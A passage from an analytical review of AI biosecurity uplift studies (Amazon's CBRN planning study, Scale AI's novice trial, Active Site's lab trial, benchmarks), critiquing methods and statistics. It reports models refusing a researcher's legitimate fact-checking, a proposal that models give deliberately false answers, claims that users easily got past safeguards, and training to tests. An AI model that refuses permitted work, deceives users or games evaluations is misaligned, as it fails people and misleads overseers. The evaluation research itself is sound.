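Amazon's researchers add that including experts would have inflated the measured effect. This is unconvincing, because if each group had a similar share of experts, their existing knowledge would raise all the groups' scores about equally. Experts may also gain more from AI than novices do. They did in OpenAI's trial, although the experts in that trial used a less restricted version of GPT-4, which may explain the difference. Because Amazon's study excluded experts, its results provide no evidence about skilled users such as the scientists in Anthropic's five cases.

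The researchers divided participants into three groups:

- The crossover group planned for six hours with only the internet, then came back on another day and spent four hours revising their plans with the model.
- The control group planned on the first day with only the internet.
- The treatment group used the model from the start.

This design separates two kinds of help. The researchers measured "generative uplift", meaning help with writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the treatment group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. They measured "revisionist uplift", meaning help with improving a plan, by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with that group's first drafts.

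At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The technical experts scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The operational experts estimated how likely the authorities were to stop the plot and whether the attacker could carry out the non-scientific work. Both panels also judged the plan as a whole. An extra expert joined when two ratings were far apart, for example by three or more points on a 0-to-10 scale.

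The researchers decided in advance that the model would count as providing material uplift if at least one of these measures improved by a set amount in both comparisons. The gain had to be statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and equal at least 10% of the scale (one point on a scale from 0 to 10, or ten percentage points on an estimated probability). Setting the rule beforehand kept them from choosing a definition of "material" that suited their results.

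### Results by domain

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 137 | 139 | 120 | 135 |
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |

Although the chemical result was "No", revising plans with the model improved their operational side by nearly enough to count as material. The technical side showed no uplift. In the biological domain, the researchers found no material uplift, operational or technical, and described the risk as the least concerning of the four.

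The radiological result is harder to interpret because the rule requires a gain in both comparisons, but the written account emphasises only the technical gains of people who had the model from the start. Technical experts estimated that these people's plans had an average 28% chance of delivering a weapon, compared with 17% for the plans that the crossover group had revised with the model.

Amazon had apparently reported the same study six months earlier. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nemesys study with the same pattern of results and concludes that the model stayed below the "overall" threshold. Gupta and colleagues, who do not name their model, also report a result below the threshold overall. Yet the radiological domain passed all their tests, and Amazon's framework refers to "a CBRN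 weapon", which suggests that one domain should be enough to cross the threshold. Neither paper explains how the four domains were combined into one verdict.

### Expert-level instruction without uplift

Experts rated 69% of the sampled AI-assisted chemical content as expert-level or better, but the model provided no material uplift in that domain. These results are compatible because uplift is the improvement over work done without the model, which can be small even when the AI-assisted content is good.

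The researchers applied the expert-level test only to AI-assisted work, so nobody can tell from the data whether the model raised the share of plans rated expert-level, or by how much. If, hypothetically, 65% of the internet-only plans would also have earned that rating, the model would have raised the share by only four percentage points.

Good advice may also fail to reach the finished plan if someone misunderstands it, leaves it out or runs out of time. It is unclear how much this affects the rating, because the paper describes the rated items as plans in one sentence and as conversations with the model in the next. Rating the conversations would mostly measure how well the model taught, while rating the plans would also measure how people used what they learned.

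The radiological domain had almost the same share of expert-level ratings as the chemical domain (68% and 69%) but the opposite result for uplift. At least in this study, the quality of the instruction poorly predicted whether it helped. The researchers call expert-level instruction a baseline capability. Their threshold for it was also low, at 10% of the sampled items.

A separate test of whether the model gave actionable instructions was even less informative. It searched each conversation for words typical of instructions and of technical writing, and in every domain 96% to 98% of the AI-assisted plans passed. A capable model would probably pass whether or not it gave any real help.

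### The cost of recruiting and grading

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and manual vetting and other checks left 527 usable "teams", each apparently one person. Those people spent nearly 4,000 hours writing and revising plans.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 uplift studies with the researchers behind them and found a median of 110 participants per study. Amazon's study was almost five times as large, but it split its participants across four domains and three groups, with 35 to 49 people in each combination of domain and group.

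The published group sizes imply 709 plans, since each member of the crossover group wrote two versions. Each plan needed four to six ratings, or roughly 2,800 to 4,300 in all. A single technical rating of a chemical or biological plan consisted of 17 scores: three for each of five stages and two for the plan as a whole.

The published counts do not quite match. The group sizes add up to 531 instead of 527, a difference too small to affect the conclusions. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but elsewhere gives a total of 67. Probably 11 people were counted twice, because the radiological and nuclear panels each had 11 technical experts and largely overlapped. Krishna and colleagues report "nearly 800 participants" without explaining the difference, which may include graders or people whose plans were unusable.

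Neither paper gives a total cost. In his essay for METR, Righetti puts the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial at $1.9 million and says that adding another model to such a trial is fairly easy because most of the costs are fixed. Adding one to a planning study costs more because experts must grade every new plan. A second model in Amazon's study, with 45 more people in each of the four domains, would have required at least 720 more ratings.

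Time is also a problem. Righetti notes that developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could give preliminary scores for human experts to check. That would save time, but an AI grader might prefer text written by a similar model, so someone would first have to compare its scores with the experts'.

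### Plans as a stand-in for attacks

No one carried out the plans, so nobody can check the experts' estimates of success. The two panels also gave very different estimates for the same biological plans.

| Biological plans written or revised with the model | Technical experts | Operational experts | Study's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of delivering a weapon | 7% | 25% | 26% |
| Average chance of mass casualties | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |

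The researchers used the lower estimate in each row, and the biological plans fell below both thresholds. With the operational experts' estimates, the plans would have passed the threshold for mass casualties and missed the one for delivery by one percentage point. Using the lower estimate makes sense if each panel looked mainly for flaws in its own field, because a plan fails if either the science or the operation fails. But the researchers asked both panels about the whole plan, so the gap between the panels' estimates may simply reflect the experts' uncertainty.

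The thresholds come mostly from records of past plots, including START's database. The researchers checked whether experts rated AI-assisted plans at least as likely to succeed as past plots had been. The threshold for delivery was 55% for chemical plans but only 7% for radiological ones, because past radiological plots had so rarely led to an attack. A 7% chance is a strange standard for "reliably" producing and deploying a weapon. The test also didn't compare AI-assisted plans with the control group's, so plans written without AI might have passed it too.

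Written plans can make a model look more useful than it is. OpenAI observed that people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and that those without it did not always record details they had found. Higher completeness scores might therefore reflect fuller note-taking rather than greater knowledge. Nemesys tried to limit this by telling graders not to penalise brief bullet points if the author could probably have supplied more detail. Staff also removed remarks that revealed someone had used a model, though graders may still have recognised a chatbot's style.

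Someone with a plan may still be unable to carry it out. Mouton and colleagues expected executing an attack to be harder than planning it. In Active Site's laboratory trial, there were signs that AI helped novices with individual steps, but it did not significantly raise the share who completed all three core tasks.

Planning studies could also understate how much a model helps. A real attacker would have much longer than six hours and could return to the model whenever something went wrong. A plan written before the work begins does not include help with such problems.

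### Real effects that the rule could miss

Even with perfect grades, the rule could fail to detect a real gain. Suppose the model's true effect on one measure is exactly 10% of the scale, the smallest gain that counts as material. The measured gain will fall below 10% by chance about half the time. The rule requires a large enough gain in both comparisons, so if their errors were independent, this measure would pass only about one time in four. The significance test could make passing even less likely. The study had many measures and needed only one to pass, which partly makes up for this.

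Requiring both kinds of uplift protects against a chance result in one comparison, but an attacker needs only one kind of help. A model that greatly improved first drafts but not revisions would not count as providing material uplift. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds can diverge, and in at least one domain they found statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

The 10% requirement is especially hard to meet for unlikely events. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon. Even if they had given the internet-only plans no chance, the gain would have been seven percentage points, short of the required ten. Their estimates of mass casualties, which averaged 2.6%, could not have met the requirement either.

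Small differences in a plan's chance of success matter because a rise from 1% to 7% would multiply the expected number of successful attacks by seven, assuming the same number of attempts. Few experts can reliably tell a plan with a 1% chance of success from one with a 7% chance, which is a good reason not to rely on such differences. But a rule that ignores them could miss a large increase in risk.

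The study also has a flaw that could exaggerate how much the model helped. The crossover group had four extra hours to revise their plans, and no comparison group had the same time to do so without the model. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time or from seeing the plan afresh. This weakens the case for attributing the near miss in the chemical domain to AI.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* calls the study a randomized controlled trial, but its description of group assignment mentions only an attempt to balance participants' previous experience with language models. If the assignment was not otherwise random, other differences between the groups could have affected the comparison between people who planned with the model from the start and those who did not.

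*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends describing how AI changes people's behaviour instead of testing for uplift as a yes-or-no question. Amazon has to make a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model, but it could base that decision on a range of plausible gains for each domain. For example, if the range for biological plans ran from zero to just under the threshold, that would be a reason for caution even though the formal answer was "No".

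### Mitigation and retesting

Before the wider release, Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help the study had identified and by updating its filter for dangerous content. Krishna and colleagues also mention closer monitoring of the relevant topics. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up testing under the same framework.

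Amazon does not report the retest scores or the number of participants. This matters because Amazon retested the domain with the highest result, and a high result is often partly luck, so a second test would probably have produced a somewhat lower score even if Amazon had changed nothing. The radiological treatment group was also the smallest in the study, with 35 people, so chance could have had a larger effect there.

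They also do not say whether participants in the retest tried to get around the new safeguards. Amazon's framework tests the most a model can do separately from how well its safeguards hold. If participants accepted the model's refusals, a lower score would not show how much help a more persistent user could get.

Krishna and colleagues interpret the chemical, biological and nuclear results as confirmation that Amazon's existing safeguards were effective, but the study did not test this. People may have gained little from the model because it refused to help, because the internet was already good enough, or because they made poor use of good answers. To find out whether the safeguards made the difference, Amazon would have had to add a group that used the same model without them.

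## Scale AI's trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks

Nobody carried out the plans in Amazon's study, so its results rested on experts' opinions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by setting problems with known answers for people who knew little biology. Some participants could use AI models, while others had only the internet. They worked entirely on computers, which is what "in silico" means. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley, and published it in February 2026.

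### Participants, tasks and models

The researchers defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants to report their own backgrounds. Ten of the 57 had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, and they answered questions from six benchmarks over two months. The other 47 had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and could program, and most of them attempted a single long problem. Some people in both groups had already worked on testing language models.

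The researchers randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work with or without AI. The other ten participants alternated between the two from task to task. This let the researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, so differences in ability between people didn't matter. But the alternation wasn't random assignment, so only the programmers' part of the study was a randomized controlled trial.

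| Task set | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in studying human diseases | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory methods | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | General research skills | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 4 hours |
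| ABC-Bench | Three coding problems | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 6 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One problem in six parts | 13 hours |

The time limit applied to each question or problem in the first six sets and in World Class Biology. The 13 hours for Long-Form Virology included two hours of reading.

Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could check one against another. By late 2026 all of these models were more than a year old. The comparison group could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that participants secretly used other models. However, most of those answering written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for good results, so they had little reason to cheat and less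 reason to try hard than a real attacker would.

### How much AI helped

The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Adjusted accuracy rose by a smaller factor, roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. If accuracy without AI is taken as 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%.

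The average score rose about fourfold on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, from 10.4% to 41.3%, and more than fivefold on the Virology Capabilities Test, from 5.1% to 27.7%.

These multiples depend on how the tests award marks. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that an answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. If someone has a 65% chance of judging each of seven statements correctly, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all seven right is 0.65⁷, or about 5%. Raising the 65% to 83% raises that chance to 27%. A moderate improvement on single statements can therefore produce a fivefold gain in the score. People with AI also did better on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers, so strict marking increased the size of the improvement but was not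 its only cause.

The same ten people supplied the data for six of the eight task sets. A different ten people might have used the models much better or worse.

The coding problems had about 15 participants each. On one, the average score was 17% without AI and 78% with it. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero. Long-Form Virology was the only task set where AI did not help. People without it averaged 58% and people with it 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups had received the main scientific paper they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the model's advantage. If they are right, some of the gain on other task sets came from finding the right source quickly. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

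Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The experts averaged 22.2% in virology and 31.0% on human pathogens, both below the novices with AI. The experts did better on general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But the experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison does not show how the two groups would have done with equal time. *ABC-Bench* (2026) lists precisely specified human baselines among its principles for designing biosecurity benchmarks, and the unequal conditions in this trial illustrate why they matter.

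### People who scored below the models they used

Zhang and colleagues also gave many of the questions directly to the models, with no human user.

| Task set | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 11% on average, 21% for the best |

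Someone who copied a model's answer every time would have matched its score. People who scored lower than the model must have asked poor questions, relied on a weaker model or replaced right answers with wrong ones. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed, but a novice often can't tell which of two confidently worded answers is correct. Even when people with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time.

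Part of the gap exists because the researchers could pick the best model after marking the answers, which the participants could not do. The gap seems to be reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the back-and-forth between person and model. A simpler possible explanation is that some participants had found questions from that exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

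An assessor who had tested only the models would have expected novices to score about 49% on general molecular biology, but they scored 25%. Testing only novices would have missed abilities available to more practised users, or to a program that passes questions straight to the model. A study of users also goes out of date as people learn to use AI, even if the model stays the same. Testing both on the same questions helps to explain a poor result. If the model does well alone but its users do badly, the obstacle is how they use it, which could change without a new model.

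### The finding about safeguards

The paper's abstract overstates the evidence when it says that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The researchers used language models and other software to sort participants' written comments, and the 89.6% were those whose comments gave no sign of difficulty. The suggested topics for those comments included moments when a model was unhelpful, but not refusals or safeguards. Many of the questions were also about ordinary biology, which there is no reason for a model to refuse.

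The published percentages also fit a total of 77, more than the 57 people in the study, so they probably count something other than individuals. The same sorting process recorded "LLM refusal" for 22% of the group that had no AI model, so either the label has an unexpected meaning or the software made mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that plausible but false answers may deter misuse better than refusals, which users recognise and try to get around. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, repeats the suggestion in its summary. The study did not compare the two approaches, and false answers would also mislead legitimate scientists. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, so he did the checking himself. If the models had invented answers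 instead, errors could have ended up in the review.

### What a benchmark score can show

Benchmarks remain popular mainly because they are much easier to run than studies of people. For Beam's assessment, Reflection asked 13 models 200 molecular biology questions three times each, and software could mark all 7,800 answers. *BioTIER* (2026) concludes that studies of users are too slow and costly to replace tests of models without users. Ho and Berg add that benchmarks are the only biological evaluations that allow easy numerical comparisons between companies and over time. In mid-2025, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

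A benchmark is saturated when models score so highly that it can no longer distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites evidence of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. It also reports that records of how models reached their correct answers still contain information about their ability, so an old test may still be of some use. In biology, models mostly scored below the human baselines in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they scored clearly above them on most public multiple-choice tests.

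A comparison with experts can stop being informative even sooner. In Beam's assessment, all 13 models scored between 43% and 59% on molecular biology, above the expert reference score of 33%, so the comparison could not help anyone choose between them.

If participants in Scale AI's study could find test questions online, those questions could also have been in a model's training data, and a high score might then reflect memorization. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that developers can make this worse by training a model to do well on a particular test instead of improving the underlying skill. Keeping questions private reduces both problems, but then outsiders can't judge their quality.

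That review also raises the more basic question of whether scores on written or computer-based tasks predict what happens in a laboratory. Ho and Berg treat a poor score as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a good score as ambiguous. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test more informative than LAB-Bench because it targets tacit knowledge, though multiple-choice questions generally do not test the physical skills that people learn by doing. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that its designers planted in published procedures, but anyone doing real work could look up the correct version.

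Even a valid score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test would not be a probability of harm, because the same score is consistent with very different chances of completing a project. In an invented example, a project involves three independent problems like those on the test, and a novice with AI has a 41% chance of solving each in one attempt. With one attempt at each problem, the chance of solving all three is 0.41³, or about 7%. If the novice can make five independent attempts at each problem and recognise a correct solution, the chance of solving each one rises to 1 − 0.59⁵, or 93%, and the chance of solving all three to about 80%. The score also does not measure how many problems a real project would involve, whether feedback would reveal mistakes, or whether anyone would start.

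SecureBio helped to create several of these tests, and its *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question. Turner's review is mainly about that question. He drew on hundreds of papers to examine what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, started the review as an introduction for new members of his laboratory.

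### An earlier case against the evidence

Much of this criticism is older than the Scale AI study. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that researchers had neither a sound account of how AI could lead to biological harm nor a reliable way of testing it. They found few studies, and these were often speculative and sometimes published with little detail. Of four that examined whether language models helped with planning, one had no internet-only group, and the same contractor was involved in the other three.

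They judged that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. This conclusion was stronger than their evidence allowed, because they relied heavily on the RAND and OpenAI planning studies, which could not rule out a real effect. Some of the authors also worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which have an interest in how strictly governments regulate models.

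Peppin and colleagues' recommendations have held up better. They wanted researchers to study the whole pathway to harm instead of one early stage, pay more attention to AI built specifically for biology, and use tests with clear comparison groups and realistic conditions. They also said that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. They kept their main conclusions in the version they published in June 2025.

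Later studies have addressed part of the challenge. Zhang and colleagues included an internet-only group, let people use several models and gave them hours to work. They found that AI can help novices with biology questions far more than the internet does, at least with mid-2025 models. The 2024 judgement about access to information is therefore out of date for this kind of task.

Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI did not significantly raise completion rates, tested a later part of the pathway than Scale AI's. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) treats the two trials as complementary because Scale AI's tested knowledge and reasoning and Active Site's tested physical work. Neither trial followed people from written questions into the laboratory, so nobody yet knows how well success on the questions predicts success in the laboratory. Scale AI's study used general-purpose chatbots,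 so it did little to address the concern about specialised biological AI.

Zhang and colleagues sometimes write as if they had closed this gap. They suggest that AI may be weakening the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", although no participant handled any biological material. They do acknowledge that it is an urgent open question how their findings carry over to a laboratory.

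### Limiting the study's own hazard

Keeping the work on computers also limited the trial's danger, since nobody made anything physical. Participants agreed not to share the questions, and the researchers who collected their answers could not see the correct answers to the unpublished tests. The paper reports overall results and leaves out instructions that would help someone cause harm.

The researchers still described their main finding as a potential attention hazard, because people with little training could learn from it that AI could help them perform like experts. They decided to publish because concealing the finding would hide a fast-changing risk from those who need to prepare for it. This argument is reasonable for the overall scores, which are useful to developers and governments and give an attacker little practical help. It is weaker for the claim that safeguards barely hinder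 users, which is poorly supported and could encourage someone to attempt misuse. The researchers do not discuss that claim in their statement on hazards.

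## Active Site's laboratory trial

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' odds of answering biology questions correctly were about four times as high with AI. To test whether such help carries over to a wet lab, Hong and colleagues ran a randomized controlled trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, the non-profit whose result forecasters had tried to predict. AI did not raise the completion rate. Some commentators blamed a lack of tacit knowledge, but a later review of the records showed that the models had often given wrong advice.

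### Eight weeks with little instruction

The researchers recruited adults in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. About 81% were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, so many of these laboratory novices already had some background in biology. About a third came from other sciences, technology, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities and other subjects.

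After everyone had taken a four-hour course on using AI, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

The AI group could use the internet and any leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore tested what the models could do, which may be more than ordinary customers could get from them. The internet group had search engines, videos and scientific papers, but the researchers blocked AI tools on its devices and network. To keep outside experts from helping, they also blocked email and messaging and let the internet group read online forums but not post questions. Only four people in that group later admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding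 them did not change the conclusions.

Participants attempted five tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks and an extension. The core tasks represented parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that the results could not be combined into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked.

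Before the participants started, the researchers registered their main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. After the sessions ended, they lowered the standard for success on one core task to a fifth of its original level, because the supplies they had provided made the original standard unrealistic. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group.

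The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Two coordinators collected samples from both groups and mixed them, and participants went by code names such as "Wise Wolf".

### More progress, but no more completions

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The researchers counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having completed the tasks. They tested only for a benefit from AI and found no sign of one (P = 0.759).

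Other results were more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was on one of the core tasks, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. On the other four tasks, the difference ranged from two percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group.

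Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the largest gap widened to 79.7% against 62.5% and became statistically significant (P = 0.025). That result is suggestive at best, because the researchers tested four tasks without a correction for multiple tests like OpenAI's. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Comparing only the people who kept attending could also bias the result if AI affected who stayed, although 64 remained in each group.

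Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, and the exception was the final step of a core task. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, gives the figure as 16 of 17.) These results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the sixth step of a task has already completed the first five, so an early lead can carry over to every later step. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

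Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. On the one task with enough successes to examine, heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed.

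### What nine completions can show

So few participants finished that a handful of people could have changed the result. If two more people with AI had finished and two fewer without it, the success rates would have been 7.8% with AI and 3.9% without, and the trial would have appeared to show that AI doubled novices' chances.

The researchers had not expected this problem. Pilot work led them to plan for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters were also too optimistic. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

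n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. With the planned rates, the formula gives about 72 people per group, close to the 75 that the researchers aimed for. If AI instead doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula would give about 350 per group.

The researchers calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would raise the rate to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling.

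Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. The model assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, though AI may help more with some than others. Data from tasks that many people completed can therefore inform the estimates for tasks that few completed.

| Measure | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
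| All three core tasks, statistical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical new task of this kind, statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Slightly fewer people finished the core tasks with AI, but the model's estimate for those tasks is still above 1 because it draws on tasks where the AI group did better. The model gives a 78% probability that AI helped at all with the core tasks, and an 85.5% probability that it would help with a typical new task.

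These are reasonable best guesses, but they depend on the assumption that AI's effects on different tasks are related. That is uncertain, since the models were much better at some kinds of advice than others. The researchers also turned to this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. They describe the benefit as modest and say that the upper limit rules out effects above about 2.6 on an average task. That limit applies only to people like the participants, using models from mid-2025.

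### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

Some people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge was the barrier. Others thought the models were just not good enough yet. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, which supports the second explanation more than the original figures did. It comes from Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

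They concentrated on one core task, in which participants had to make some choices at a computer before starting the hands-on work. A language model should have been especially useful at this stage. The original data suggested that almost everyone in the AI group who got that far had chosen correctly, but many had asked for several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed which options participants had used in their last attempt.

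| AI group on one core task | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the choices | 60 | 60 |
| Made choices that could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with workable choices | 21% | 41% |

In the original coding, 56 people had made workable choices and 44 of them failed, which made practical skill look like the main problem. In the reanalysis, 31 of the 60 had chosen something that could not have worked, however skilfully they carried it out. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice.

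Tacit knowledge still matters. Of the 29 people who made workable choices, 17 failed anyway, whether through lack of skill, lack of time or bad luck. The 41% success rate could also overstate how well the others would have done with workable choices, because people who chose well may have been more capable in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether those who chose badly would also have failed in the laboratory.

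The counts cover only the AI group, so they do not show that its members chose worse than people without AI. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups asked for correct materials at similar rates, although the reanalysis casts doubt on how they scored those requests. The safest conclusion is that the models gave no advantage at a stage where better models could have.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in 2025. They also report that the newer models handle badly written prompts much better, which matters because a novice may not know how to phrase a good question. But the analysis tests only the models' advice, so it doesn't show whether better advice helps novices complete more work.

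As a rough estimate, if all 60 people had made workable choices and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. The share completing all three core tasks would have risen by less. It could not have exceeded 18%, the AI group's success rate on another core task, unless the models had also improved performance on that task.

The trial gives another reason to doubt that tacit knowledge is a uniform barrier. The researchers expected one core task to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to warn biosecurity professionals against relying too much on laboratory inexperience to prevent misuse. The article is not fully independent of the reanalysis, since both come from SecureBio and Mak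 worked on both.

### Measured against GovAI's threshold

For GovAI, Righetti modeled what would happen if AI raised the share of STEM graduates who could complete a demanding virology task by ten percentage points. In Active Site's trial, the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about ten points worse with AI to seven points better.

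That range includes a doubling, which would add only 6.6 points to the 6.6% baseline, but excludes a gain of ten points. The trial therefore provides some evidence that mid-2025 models would not have met a ten-point threshold with these people and tasks.

Righetti's hypothetical trial differs from the real one in several ways, however.

| | GovAI's threshold | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|---|
| People | STEM graduates | Mostly undergraduates, 18% from outside STEM |
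| Time | Three months | Eight weeks, 20 hours a week |
| Work | A demanding virology task | Three separate, simplified core tasks |
| Comparison group | Internet and AI no better than 2023's best | Internet only |

Participants' shorter time and lower level of education probably reduced their success rate, but simpler tasks and a ready-made laboratory probably increased it. The 6.6% baseline therefore does not show that Righetti's estimate of 1% for STEM graduates is too low. It is even less clear how the trial's design affected the measured gain from AI. Giving the comparison group no AI should have made any gain look larger than it would under GovAI's definition, but the short trial left participants little time to learn to use the models well, which may have reduced the gain.

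Completing the three tasks separately is also easier than carrying out the whole process. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or make one stage work with the next. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that those who succeeded could complete such a project on their own. But most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected success on the tasks to be strongly associated with success at the full process, which is a reason to take changes in the completion rate seriously.

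The result offers little reassurance about current models. If they avoid the mistakes in the 2025 transcripts, the gain could be larger now, and only another trial could measure it.

### Other laboratory evidence

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller study by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group had internet access, and the other had both internet access and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. Each participant had up to two attempts at a harmless three-day procedure.

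On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. According to the paper's text, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded after the second attempts, but its results table shows that laboratory tests confirmed the intended product for only three with AI and two without. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so these figures do not show what novices could have done alone.

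The pilot was more useful as a guide to designing larger studies. Volunteers in an earlier version used a model with voice and video, and repeatedly received instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. They also found the voice and video distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The pilot also showed that a task can be too easy to reveal uplift, because the comparison group succeeds without AI. Active Site's trial had the opposite problem, since almost nobody in either group finished. The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one, so that a study collects data on every stage.

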